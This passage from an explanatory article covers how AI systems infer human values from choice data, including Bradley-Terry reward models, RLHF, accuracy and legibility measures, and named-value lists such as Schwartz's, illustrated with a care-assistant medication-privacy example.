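# Predictive accuracy and legibility in AI models of human values

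## How an AI system infers values from choices

AI developers often need to estimate what people value, and they usually do this by looking at what people choose. They show someone two options, record which one the person picks, and repeat this hundreds or thousands of times. These records, which sometimes include the person's stated reasons, are called *choice data*. A computer uses them to fit a *value model*, which is whatever a system stores about what a person or group values and uses to predict or guide choices. Value models range from short texts that anyone can read to billions of numbers inside a neural network.

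The idea that one can learn about people's goals from their behaviour is older than machine learning. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces it to revealed preference theory in economics. AI developers now use it to train chatbots, adapt an assistant to a single user, and build systems that give advice when values conflict.

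### Why developers ask for comparisons

A designer could write the goal by hand, but for many tasks nobody knows how. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The designer would have to define good scrambling as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function often rewards behaviour that nobody wanted. A person could demonstrate some tasks instead, but this doesn't work for a robot with many joints and a body very different from a human's.

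Christiano and colleagues asked contractors only to watch pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and pick the better one, which took three to five seconds on average. About an hour of such feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of a course on training from human feedback that judging text is far easier than writing it, so someone who could not write a good answer can often still pick the better of two.

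Contractors could also mark two clips as equally good or say that they could not compare them, but the researchers excluded the incomparable pairs from the data. This hardly matters for clips of a robot, but when two values conflict, "I can't compare these" may be the most informative answer a person can give.

### Four cases of missed medicine

A care assistant program might help an older patient at home and keep track of his medicine. If the patient has asked it to keep his health private and then misses a dose, the program has to decide whether to tell his daughter.

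One person judges four versions of this case. Each version is a written report that includes a score from 0 to 10 for the risk of the missed dose.

| Medicine | Risk | Judgement | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamins | 1 | Keep silent | Short |
| Insulin | 9 | Tell | Long |
| Antidepressant | 3 | Keep silent | Short |
| Heart medicine | 7 | Tell | Long |

The obvious reading is that this person respects the patient's privacy until the danger becomes serious, but the reports in the two "tell" cases are also long.

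The example is invented, but it is close to real cases. Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues (2026), in *Building a companion*, describe ElliQ, a table-top robot for older people who live alone. It keeps track of a user's medicines and can notify a caregiver when the user feels unwell. Its maker, which employs two of the paper's authors, also promises to share data only with the user's explicit permission, and that promise could easily conflict with notifying a caregiver. The patient's request is plausible too. Lee, Deshields and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, interviewed ten older adults with cognitive decline, each along with a friend or relative who cared for them, and found that older adults hid from their adult children how much care they were getting.

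Researchers in machine ethics use a similar case, the "Medication Dilemma", as a standard test. In the version in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024), a resident acknowledges a reminder to take his medicine, but the robot detects that he has not taken it. The robot can report this to a care worker, only log it, or remind him again. It has adjustable settings for how strongly it favours the resident's autonomy and his wellbeing. The care assistant has no such settings and must work out the balance from the four judgements.

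### From choices to scores

The standard tool for this is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the same course, derives it in two steps. Give every option a positive strength p, and let the chance that a person picks A over B be A's share of the total, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Then write each strength as e^u, where u is a score that can be any number, positive or negative. Dividing through gives the Bradley-Terry model:

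P(A over B) = sigmoid(u(A) − u(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1, and equal scores give one half. Suppose a value model gives "tell" half a point for each unit of risk, and gives "keep silent" a flat 2.5 points for the patient's privacy. In the insulin case, telling scores 4.5 and silence scores 2.5. The difference is 2, and sigmoid(2) = 1 / (1 + 0.135) = 0.88, so the model predicts an 88% chance that the person will choose to tell. Adding 100 points to both scores would not change the prediction, which depends only on their difference, so a score of 4.5 means nothing by itself. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work in much the same way, with the difference between two players' Elo points giving an estimate of who will win.

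Fitting the model means finding the weights, here 0.5 and 2.5. The computer starts from arbitrary values, calculates the probability they give each choice the person made, and takes minus the logarithm of that probability as a penalty. The penalty for the insulin choice is 0.13, and it would have been 2.13 if the person had kept silent. The computer then shifts the weights in whatever direction lowers the total penalty, and repeats. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, identifies this as logistic regression applied to differences in score. Logistic regression is the ordinary statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

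Any tipping point between risk 3 and risk 7 fits all four judgements. Doubling both weights would lower the penalty further, but only because the model would assign higher probabilities to the same four answers. The general recipe that Casper and colleagues give includes a regulariser, an extra term that can limit this growth in the weights. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which means that no prediction can rise above 95%.

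According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the formula also assumes that people's choices depend only on the difference between scores and that their preferences are transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C will very probably prefer A to C. Real choices violate both assumptions. Lambert adds that preferences drift while people are still labelling, that they change with the framing of the question, and that helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste are all reduced to one number. The model can still be useful. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats it as a local approximation, not a claim that human values are literally a single number. But as an approximation, a score can predict a person's choices well without describing how the person arrived at them.

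### How a reward model trains an assistant

When the options are answers from a chatbot, developers call the value model a *reward model*. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one score that represents human preference. According to Lambert, developers usually build a reward model by adding a single layer to a language model. The language model already converts text into a long row of numbers, and the added layer converts that row into a score.

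OpenAI's InstructGPT is the classic case. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model was trained on these comparisons, which covered some 33,000 prompts. In the next stage, the assistant writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the assistant can move from its original behavior. The reward model replaces the contractors at this stage, so no person needs to read the answers. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

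Ouyang and colleagues described the result of their training as alignment to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to "human values" in any broader sense. Even the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose data was used in training with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6% accuracy. Outsiders can seldom run such checks on commercial systems because few developers release both their human preference data and their method of collecting it. Lambert calls the link from data to behaviour largely unaudited.

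### Adapting to one user, advising on one decision

A single reward model blends the preferences of people who disagree. An assistant that serves one person should ideally use that person's own scores, but one user supplies far too few choices to fit a whole neural network. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a method in which all users share a small set of reward components and the system infers only how much weight each user puts on each component. A handful of choices can be enough to infer those weights. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds its personal reward models this way, as weighted sums of shared reward functions, and lets one person put a negative weight on a function that another person weights positively. Each user's short list of weights would be easy to read if the components had names, but training does not name them.

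Predicting individuals is also still hard. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test built for this purpose, found that state-of-the-art reward models struggle significantly.

A value model that gives advice has to meet a different requirement, because somebody has to act on the advice and may have to defend the decision. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) describe MedEthEx, an early system they built only to advise whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. They scored both options on the duties of avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. From four judged cases out of 18 possible ones, the program learned a rule that a person can say aloud, which is that the health worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow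 some harm or deprive the patient of a great deal of benefit.

That rule covered the other 14 cases too. Four examples were enough because people had already done the hard part, choosing the three duties and scoring every option by hand. Anderson and colleagues considered giving each duty a simple weight, but decided that weights could not express how the duties relate to one another and used logical rules instead. Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* describes a later test in which a similar rule ran on Nao, a humanoid robot. Nao reminded a patient to take medicine and emailed an overseer only once the patient stood to suffer harm or lose considerable benefit.

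### Four forms of value model

MedEthEx and InstructGPT both learned from human judgements, and they stored what they learned in very different ways. For the person who judged the four medicine cases, a value model could take any of these forms:

- A list of named values in plain language, such as "respect a patient's wish for privacy" and "prevent serious harm". A language model reads the list and predicts what the person would decide in the next case.
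- A set of arguments, together with a ranking of the values they serve. "Keep silent, because he asked for privacy" attacks "tell her, because he is in danger", and the attack fails if the person ranks safety above privacy.
- A weighted sum of named features, meaning measurable properties with plain labels, such as risk. The insulin calculation used one, and anybody can work out from its two weights that the balance tips at a risk of 5.
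- A dense preference model, which is a neural network that predicts choices from many unnamed numbers. It might reproduce all four judgements, yet nobody could tell by reading its weights what had decided them.

Most reward models are dense. The readable forms may have lower predictive accuracy, meaning less success at predicting choices the model was not fitted to, because a short list or a few weights can't capture everything that influences a person's choices.

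The legibility of a value model is the degree to which a person can read it and say where it is wrong. One recent experiment suggests that greater legibility can come with only a small loss of predictive accuracy and may bring other benefits. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, divided a reward model into several small scorers, or experts, with a router that decides how much each expert counts for a given prompt. They trained one version with extra terms that pushed the experts to specialise. On a public set of human preferences, the specialised version predicted 70.2% of choices, against 72.9% for the ordinary one. When the researchers adapted the models to individual preferences with 50 examples, the specialised version improved by 25.8 points and the ordinary one by 9.6. A person could read where each of the specialised experts applies, such as to cooking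 questions or fiction, but not what the expert favours in a cooking answer or how the underlying language model works.

Whether a model of human values needs to be readable depends on its use. An unreadable reward model may be tolerable for ranking poems. But if the assistant tells the patient's daughter about the vitamins, the patient will want to know what it has learned about privacy and how to correct it, and he can't learn either from a high score for predicting choices.

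## What predictive accuracy and legibility mean, and how each is measured

Suppose the care assistant has records of 100 judgements by one person. A developer fits a value model to 80 of them and tests it on the other 20. The fraction it predicts correctly is its *held-out accuracy*. Testing on the same 80 would be misleading, because a large neural network can memorise them all and still fail on the next case. When data are scarce, researchers often use tenfold cross-validation. They divide the records into ten parts, fit the model to nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing.

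Accuracy depends only on which option the model favours, so it can hide a lot. Take a model that gives these probabilities for the four medicine cases:

| Medicine | Person's judgement | Model's probability of "tell" |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamins | Keep silent | 55% |
| Antidepressant | Keep silent | 60% |
| Heart medicine | Tell | 80% |
| Insulin | Tell | 95% |

With a cutoff of 50%, the model predicts "tell" every time, and its accuracy is no better than a coin toss. But it gives every "tell" case a higher probability than every "keep silent" case, so raising the cutoff to 70% would fix both mistakes. *AUC* (area under the curve) measures this ordering as the chance that a randomly chosen "tell" case gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen "keep silent" case. Here the AUC is 1, and random guessing would give 0.5.

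*Log loss* takes a model's confidence into account. It averages, over the held-out choices, the same logarithmic penalty that developers use to fit the Bradley-Terry model. Lower is better, and a model that always answers 50% has a log loss of 0.69. If a model predicts eight choices out of ten correctly and always gives its favoured option 60%, its log loss is 0.59. With the same eight correct predictions but 99% confidence each time, its log loss would be 0.93, worse than that of the model that always answers 50%, because the two mistakes are penalised so heavily. Confidence matters for an assistant that might phone a patient's daughter, since an assistant that is only 60% sure could ask the patient first.

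### Why no model predicts every choice

Even a perfect value model would get some choices wrong. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) sets out the standard theory, in which each option has a true score for a person and a random disturbance shifts each score at the moment of choice. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the exact chance of picking one option over another. Someone who knew the true scores in the insulin case would predict "tell" and be right 88% of the time. At a risk of 6, where telling scores 3 and silence scores 2.5, they would be right only 62% of the time.

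People's moral choices waver in roughly this way. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney, repeating the same six cases in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, which had 52 usable participants, people repeated their usual answer at least 99% of the time on cases where nearly everyone agreed. On three controversial cases, they departed from their usual answer 12 to 14% of the time. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer. The unusual answers took longer, so rushing doesn't seem to be the reason. People also changed their minds more often when their fitted scores for the two patients were close, as the theory of random disturbances predicts. A model that always gave each person's usual answer would be about 87% accurate on the controversial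 cases, and no model could do better without knowing what had changed between sessions.

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some answers may not express a preference at all. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT. In one set of ratings, an annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In a set of harmfulness ratings, the researchers measured each annotator's inconsistency by comparing how much the person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random groups of requests. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half, on a 100-point scale. Removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6%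 of requests.

So a model's accuracy on these verdicts depends partly on whose ratings count. The filtered verdicts may not be the right ones, because requests within a theme can differ in how harmful they are, and an annotator who draws careful distinctions may look inconsistent by this measure. The researchers simulated panels of only five annotators per request, and some verdicts also flipped when they kept only the less consistent half. They leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

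### Share of attainable signal

Because the ceiling varies from one data set to another, the same loss of accuracy can be large or small. Suppose a readable value model predicts 84% of choices on one data set, where the best available model predicts 90%. On a second data set the readable model predicts 56% and the best model 62%. The readable model trails by six points both times. But guessing already gives 50%, so it has kept 34 of the 40 points that were available on the first data set, and only 6 of the 12 on the second. The *share of attainable signal* expresses this as a fraction:

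share = (legible − chance) / (best − chance)

The share is 85% on the first data set and 50% on the second. Wang and colleagues' specialised reward model trailed the ordinary one by 2.7 points, and its share is 88% if we treat the ordinary one as the best available.

The formula adapts a measure from economics called completeness. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) defines completeness as the reduction in error that a theory achieves over a naive guess, divided by the largest reduction possible with the same information. When error is the fraction of wrong predictions, substituting one minus accuracy for each error gives the formula above.

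To estimate the largest possible reduction, Fudenberg and colleagues built a lookup table that lists every distinct question in the data and predicts the average answer to each. One of their data sets came from 179 students, who stated the smallest sure payment they would accept in place of each of 50 lotteries. The naive guess had a mean squared error of 103.81. Cumulative Prospect Theory, a psychological model of risk with four adjustable numbers, reduced this to 67.38. The lookup table reduced it to 65.58, so the theory was 95% complete. Nearly all of the remaining error came from people giving different answers to the same question, and no rule that used only the lottery could have predicted those differences. On another task, in which people tried to imitate a run of coin flips, the better of two theories was only 14% complete.

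A lookup table needs many answers to each question, but value models often deal with situations that come up only once, so researchers have to use the strongest neural network they have as "best". If that network falls short of the true ceiling, the readable model's share comes out too high. In *TASTE*, for example, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked professional designers to compare AI-generated graphics. A small neural network trained on the results reached 61.1% accuracy, while the benchmark for a single designer was 74.1%. A readable model with 58% accuracy would have a share of 72% measured against the network, but 33% measured against the designer. Even the designer's score may not be a strict limit, since a model that has learned from many designers could in principle predict a panel's majority better than any one member.

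If researchers use the same ratings to estimate the ceiling and to test the model, the estimated ceiling also partly reflects random noise in those ratings. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses this by splitting each item's annotators into two groups, one for estimating the ceiling and one for testing the model. Under this procedure, a score that exceeds the ceiling by more than chance allows counts as a sign of an error, such as leaked test answers, rather than superhuman performance.

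The ceiling also rises with better information. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted people into three groups by their earlier choices, the error of the lookup approach fell from 65.58 to 55.45. A high completeness score can also reflect mere flexibility. A theory that could fit any data would be 100% complete but explain nothing, so *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) pairs completeness with a measure of restrictiveness. Researchers fit the theory to synthetic data sets and see how closely it can match them, as *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes. A value list that reads "be honest, except when kindness matters more" would probably match most of these data sets.

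### How much a description of a person adds

High accuracy may reveal little about any particular person. Nearly everyone in the kidney study agreed on the uncontroversial cases, so a model could predict those answers without knowing who was choosing. *Predictive V-information* isolates what a description of the person contributes. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, adapted it from an earlier measure and calculate it in four steps:

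1. Train a language model to predict people's ratings from the question alone.
2. Train a second copy on the question together with a description of the person.
3. Test both on people whose ratings played no part in the training.
4. Subtract the second model's log loss from the first's.

If the log loss falls from 0.65 to 0.55 when the second model gets a description, the description carries 0.10 units of V-information. Suppose that giving the model the person's actual past ratings lowers the loss further, to 0.51. The ratings then carry 0.14 units, and the description has kept 71% of their usable information. Sorensen and colleagues ran this comparison on value profiles, which are short texts about a person's values that a language model inferred from past ratings. They found that the best profiles kept over 70% of the usable information on all four of their large data sets.

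V-information measures only the information that a given family of models, V, can use to make predictions, so a profile in Finnish would carry none for a model that can't read Finnish. A description can also carry V-information without being about values. On a survey of American opinions, a person's political affiliation was highly predictive, though it doesn't describe what the person cares about or why.

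### Four things "legible" can mean

People call a value model legible when its parts have names, when those names accurately describe what the parts do, when a person can predict the model's output, or when a person can edit the model. A model can have any of these properties and lack another.

Names are the easiest to provide. The care assistant's weighted sum has a part called "risk", while a dense preference model has only numbered connections. But both "tell" cases came with long reports, so a feature labeled "risk" might respond to length instead, in which case its name wouldn't be faithful. A developer can test this by lengthening the vitamins report without changing the danger it describes, and checking whether the feature's value changes.

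Some names are unfaithful because they have no single meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Consistency checks won't detect this, because each annotator may apply their own meaning consistently. If a developer fits a feature to their pooled ratings, nobody will know quite what it measures, despite its familiar name.

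Faithful feature names don't guarantee that a person can predict a model's output, because nobody can add up 300 weighted features in their head. A person may also be able to predict a model without any names. For example, a nurse who has worked alongside a dense model for a month may have noticed that it nearly always favours telling when the report is long, and could forecast most of its decisions without looking at its weights. Researchers can measure how well people predict a model directly, by showing them new cases and asking what the model will do.

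If the assistant has misjudged the patient, its model of his values needs editing. In the weighted sum, raising the points for privacy from 2.5 to 4 moves the tipping point from a risk of 5 to a risk of 8, so the assistant would then keep silent about the heart medicine. Editing a written list of values may not change the predictions of the language model that reads it, even though the list looks easier to edit than the weighted sum. A developer therefore has to check that the edit changes the decisions it should and no others.

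Two models can even make identical decisions when only one of them is readable. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) gives an example from logic. For the care assistant, it might be a rule to tell the daughter in any of three situations: the dose is critical and the patient is alone, or he has fallen and isn't answering, or he is confused and she has asked for a call. The same rule can be written as a list of requirements that must all be met. The first is "the dose is critical, or he has fallen, or he is confused", and the list needs eight requirements to cover every way of taking one condition from each situation. If each situation had five conditions, it would need 125. The long list leads to the same decision as the original rule in every possible case, so no test of predictive accuracy could tell them apart.

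### Must a readable model predict worse?

Many researchers have assumed that readable models must be less accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods," and he called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma.

One part of the argument is beyond dispute. Readable models are a subset of all models, so the best readable model can't beat the best model of any kind. But no developer knows which model is best. A developer has a limited number of choices to learn from, and a very flexible model can fit the accidents in them. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore split a model's errors into two parts. *Approximation error* is the error rate of the best model in the class, and restricting the class can only raise it or leave it the same. *Estimation error* is the extra error that comes from picking the wrong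 model in the class because the data are limited, and a restriction can lower it. With invented numbers:

| Models allowed | Choices to learn from | Approximation error | Estimation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 50 | 24% | 12% | 36% |
| Readable only | 50 | 26% | 4% | 30% |
| Any | 50,000 | 24% | 0.5% | 24.5% |
| Readable only | 50,000 | 26% | 0.1% | 26.1% |

The readable model predicts more accurately than the other model with 50 choices, but less accurately with 50,000. The top two rows resemble the situation of an assistant getting to know one patient, and the bottom two resemble that of a company training a reward model on a huge pool of comparisons.

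The kidney study offers some indirect support. Boerstler and colleagues simulated people who always followed a fixed rule, then fitted separate models to different batches of their answers. Two random forests (large collections of decision trees) agreed with each other on only 88.6% of all possible cases in the larger study, while two logistic regressions, which are much simpler models, agreed on 89.3%. For real participants, the figures were 79.6% for random forests and 82.7% for logistic regression. Agreement between models isn't accuracy, and the gaps are small, but they are in the direction the analysis suggests.

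The analysis assumes that the developer always picks the model with the fewest errors on the training data. It also assumes that each model is either readable or not, and that someone decided which ones are readable before looking at the training data. Developers who fit a model, inspect it and then declare it readable violate this last assumption.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that on many problems the readable model loses almost no accuracy, even with plenty of data, because many different models do about equally well. Breiman named this abundance the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the *Rashomon set* as all the models whose error on the training data is within a chosen margin of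 the lowest error. As *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) notes, a trade-off arises only when none of the accurate models is readable. This is less likely when the set is larger.

Semenova and colleagues illustrate the point with a class of 100,000 models, of which 1% are good. If 526 of them are simple, and those 526 are a random sample, the chance that at least one is good exceeds 99%. The researchers acknowledge that real simple models are not a random sample. Their more realistic version of the argument assumes that every complex model has a simple one close to it, and that small changes in a model's predictions cause only small changes in its error. A simple model needs to do well on *future* data, and nobody can check that in advance. The best available hint that one will is that several very different methods all reach about the same accuracy.

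Rudin thinks the Rashomon effect is common because of noise. When outcomes are partly random, the data can't separate good models from slightly better ones, and extra complexity mostly fits the randomness. She describes predicting manhole fires in New York from old, messy records, where complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Engineers could read the logistic regression, and their comments helped her team correct the data. Her idea of a simple model is broader than Breiman's and covers anything that fits on an index card, including weighted sums, curves and carefully optimised decision trees.

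Human choices are noisy, so this argument ought to favour readable value models. But Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate in vision and language, where the right answer is usually not random, and a value model often has to interpret language as well as predict noisy choices. For example, a few weights may capture well how a person weighs privacy against danger, but the model may also need to determine whether a patient's rambling remark was a request for privacy. A neural network could do this and supply the result as a named feature in a readable weighted sum, but nobody could read how the network had arrived at that feature.

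In other fields, the measured gaps in accuracy between readable and opaque models are mostly modest. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug-research tasks, in which the main readable model trailed the best opaque one by less than 5% in accuracy and 0.1 in AUC on average. But a loss of 0.1 in AUC is not trivial. If the opaque model had an AUC of 0.85 and the readable one 0.75, the readable model would have 71% of the opaque model's improvement over chance, which is an AUC of 0.5.

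An accurate, readable model may be hard to find even when one exists. In the logic example from Dziugaite and colleagues, a computer can learn the long list of requirements in a reasonable time, but under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can always find the short rule. Rudin agrees that finding such a model requires solving hard computational problems, but she points out that computers have become far more powerful since Breiman designed his decision trees. They can now find an accurate small tree within minutes, even for large data sets.

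## Lists of named values

The simplest readable value model is a list of values in order of importance. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the best-known set, which has ten. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, summarise them in four groups:

| Group | Value | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
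| | Stimulation | Novelty and excitement |
| | Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success through competence |
| | Power | Status and control |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability |
| | Conformity | Restraint under social norms |
| | Tradition | Respect for inherited customs |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people close to you |
| | Universalism | The welfare of all people and nature |

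Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as security and conformity, reflect compatible motives, while values on opposite sides, such as power and universalism, conflict.

Earlier researchers usually studied values by asking about attitudes in one area of life at a time, such as religion, politics or work. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) calls the results piecemeal and recommends Schwartz's values because they cover broad motivations that matter in every area. An AI assistant needs the same generality because it will face situations that no questionnaire covers.

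In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Instruments*, Schwartz presents four questionnaires for measuring the values. The European Social Survey uses the 21-item PVQ21. Each item describes a person, and respondents mark how similar that person is to them. GESIS, a German research institute that documents the scale, lists six possible answers, from 1 for "very much like me" to 6 for "not like me at all". A value's score is the average of the answers to its items, and sorting the ten scores from lowest to highest ranks the values. Someone who answers 1 and 2 to the security items and 3 and 4 to the self-direction items scores 1.5 for security and 3.5 for self-direction, so security ranks higher.

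### One ranking for every situation

Suppose the person who judged the four medicine cases ranks privacy above safety. A care assistant that follows this ranking will stay silent every time, which is right only for the vitamins and the antidepressant. If it ranks safety first, it will tell the daughter every time, which is right only for the heart medicine and the insulin. Either way it scores 50%, because the order of two values can't represent how much is at stake. Adding more values won't help unless one of them applies in some of the four cases and not in others.

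Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, tested how well real people's rankings carry over to particular situations. Their dataset, Re3Culture, covers more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in the 21-item questionnaire, then chose questions they considered realistic, important in their culture and likely to get a different answer elsewhere. For each question, they picked the values that mattered, ranked them and wrote a response. The dataset has rankings and responses for more than 6,000 questions.

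A language model translated the values that participants had picked into Schwartz's ten. The researchers then checked whether each pair of values a participant had ranked for a question came in the same order in their questionnaire results. The order matched about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants' own questionnaires matched their rankings more often than those of people with dissimilar profiles did, so the answers contained information about the person, but very little of it helped predict how that person ranked values in a particular situation.

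Part of the reason is that priorities depend on the topic. Averaged across the four cultures, conformity had more weight than self-direction on questions about law, rights and social justice (0.201 against 0.153), but less on personal life choices (0.115 against 0.361). No single ranking can match both sets of priorities. These are group averages, and participants chose their own topics, so the figures don't prove that any one person's priorities reversed.

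Participants' rankings for a specific question matched their responses much better. A language model judged that the response fitted the chosen values in 95.3% of cases. But only 34.9% of responses clearly reflected the order of the values, and when the researchers swapped the top two, the model still judged that the response fitted in 84.5% of cases. So most of the agreement came from which values participants picked, and little from how they ranked them. Participants had also made each ranking just before writing the response it was supposed to guide, so the 95.3% measures consistency and can't be compared with the 53%, which comes from an attempt at prediction.

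A ranking made for one question might still help with a similar one. Rankings were most alike when both questions came from the same culture and topic, and less alike when the topics differed, even within a culture.

A list for a whole community also raises the problem of whose values to include. By the researchers' measure, demographic groups within a culture differed almost as much (0.306) as the cultures differed from one another (0.354). Participants answered once for themselves and once for what they believed their community expects, and the two sets of answers didn't fully match. When language models played community members, their answers were mostly closer to the perceived expectations than to people's own values.

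### Recognising a value in a piece of text

An AI system that uses named values also has to recognise them, which can be hard even in the medicine cases. Telling the daughter about the insulin could express security, because it protects the patient's health, or benevolence, because it serves his welfare.

Chetvergov and colleagues tested how well 20 language models could label 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's values. The models' first choice was correct 68.3% of the time on average, and the best model reached 85.9%. In about half of the mistakes, the model chose a neighbouring value in the circle, twice as often as the models' overall labelling tendencies would predict. Some pairs of values were confused mostly in one direction. The models labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence (80% for one model), but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism.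 Mistaking universalism for benevolence can mean reading a demand for equal access as a story about charity.

Two human annotators picked the same value for only 62.4% of the texts, so the names of the values leave a lot of room for interpretation. The best model doesn't necessarily outperform people, because two other language models had supplied the correct answers, and the researchers kept only texts on which those two agreed. If the language model in the Re3Culture test made similar mistakes when it translated participants' values, the questionnaires may be slightly better guides than the 53% indicates.

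Researchers have also used named values to describe the data that trains chatbots. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) labelled 6,501 entries from a public Anthropic dataset by hand, then trained a classifier, which was about 80% accurate, to label the rest. In the hand-labelled part, 37% of entries fell under information seeking, 31% under wisdom and knowledge, and 3% under justice and rights. The team analysed both chosen and rejected answers, so these figures describe what the conversations were about more than why one answer was chosen.

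Yao and colleagues studied PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries compare chatbot answers and explain their preferences in their own words. Even in conversations about values or controversial subjects, only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the person's values. Helpfulness came up in 55.7%, factual accuracy in 29.5% and fluency in 17.4%, and many people gave several reasons. For the pairs of answers that differed most in the values they expressed, still only 10.4% of explanations mentioned value agreement.

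People don't always state their reasons, and someone may call an answer helpful partly because it matches their outlook, so the 11.4% figure could be too low. But a list of only moral values would probably miss much of what decides these preferences. A choice also doesn't show which value was behind it. In Re3Culture, one participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The participant from Singapore cared about accurate, verifiable information, and the one from China cared about social harm and public order.

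### Value profiles

A list can contain much more than single words. The value profiles of Sorensen and colleagues are bulleted lists, and their method uses two language models. The *encoder* receives some of a person's past ratings and writes the list, and it is allowed to speculate. The *decoder* receives the list and a new question, and estimates the probability of each rating the person could give.

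The researchers trained only the decoder, partly so that the encoder's lists would stay in ordinary language. On a dataset of chatbot conversations that people had rated for toxicity, one profile included the entries "High tolerance for offensive language and behavior" and "Narrow definition of toxicity".

The researchers trained a separate decoder for each kind of information about a person. These are the accuracies on two of the datasets:

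| Information given to the decoder | Survey of American opinions | Hate speech ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 52.0% | 70.5% |
| Question and demographics | 61.0% | 70.7% |
| Question and value profile | 60.3% | 74.8% |
| Question, demographics and value profile | 62.4% | 75.0% |
| Question and up to 32 past ratings | 62.3% | 76.3% |

Demographics slightly outperformed the profiles on the opinion survey, but not on any of the other four datasets that included demographics. On hate speech, 18 facts about each person, including age, race, religion and politics, added almost nothing.

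The quality of a profile depended heavily on which model wrote it. On hate speech, profiles by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept 76% of the usable information in people's past ratings, while profiles by a small model, Gemma 2 9B, kept only 18% of it.

The researchers also checked that changes to a profile affect predictions in a sensible way. When asked whether it is moral to choose not to get a vaccine, the decoder gave "moral" a probability of 92% with a profile that stressed individual liberty, and "immoral" 94% with one that put the collective good first. In a larger test, Gemini had to match two profiles to their predictions, and it succeeded 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. The researchers had picked the profiles whose predictions differed most, and no people took part, so the test doesn't show whether a person would notice a subtle error.

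### Principles inferred from preferences

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, wrote lists for whole datasets as well as for individuals. In constitutional AI, a training method, developers write principles and a language model judges answers by them. The inverse method starts from the judgements and works back to the principles:

1. A language model looks at a pair of answers and the annotator's choice, and proposes principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It repeats this for every pair.
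2. A clustering program groups similar principles.
3. The program keeps one principle from each group.
4. The language model applies every remaining principle to every pair. Each principle gets a vote for one answer, or none if it isn't relevant.
5. The program discards principles that are rarely relevant or don't help, and keeps those with the most correct votes after subtracting the incorrect ones. Most of the experiments used five.

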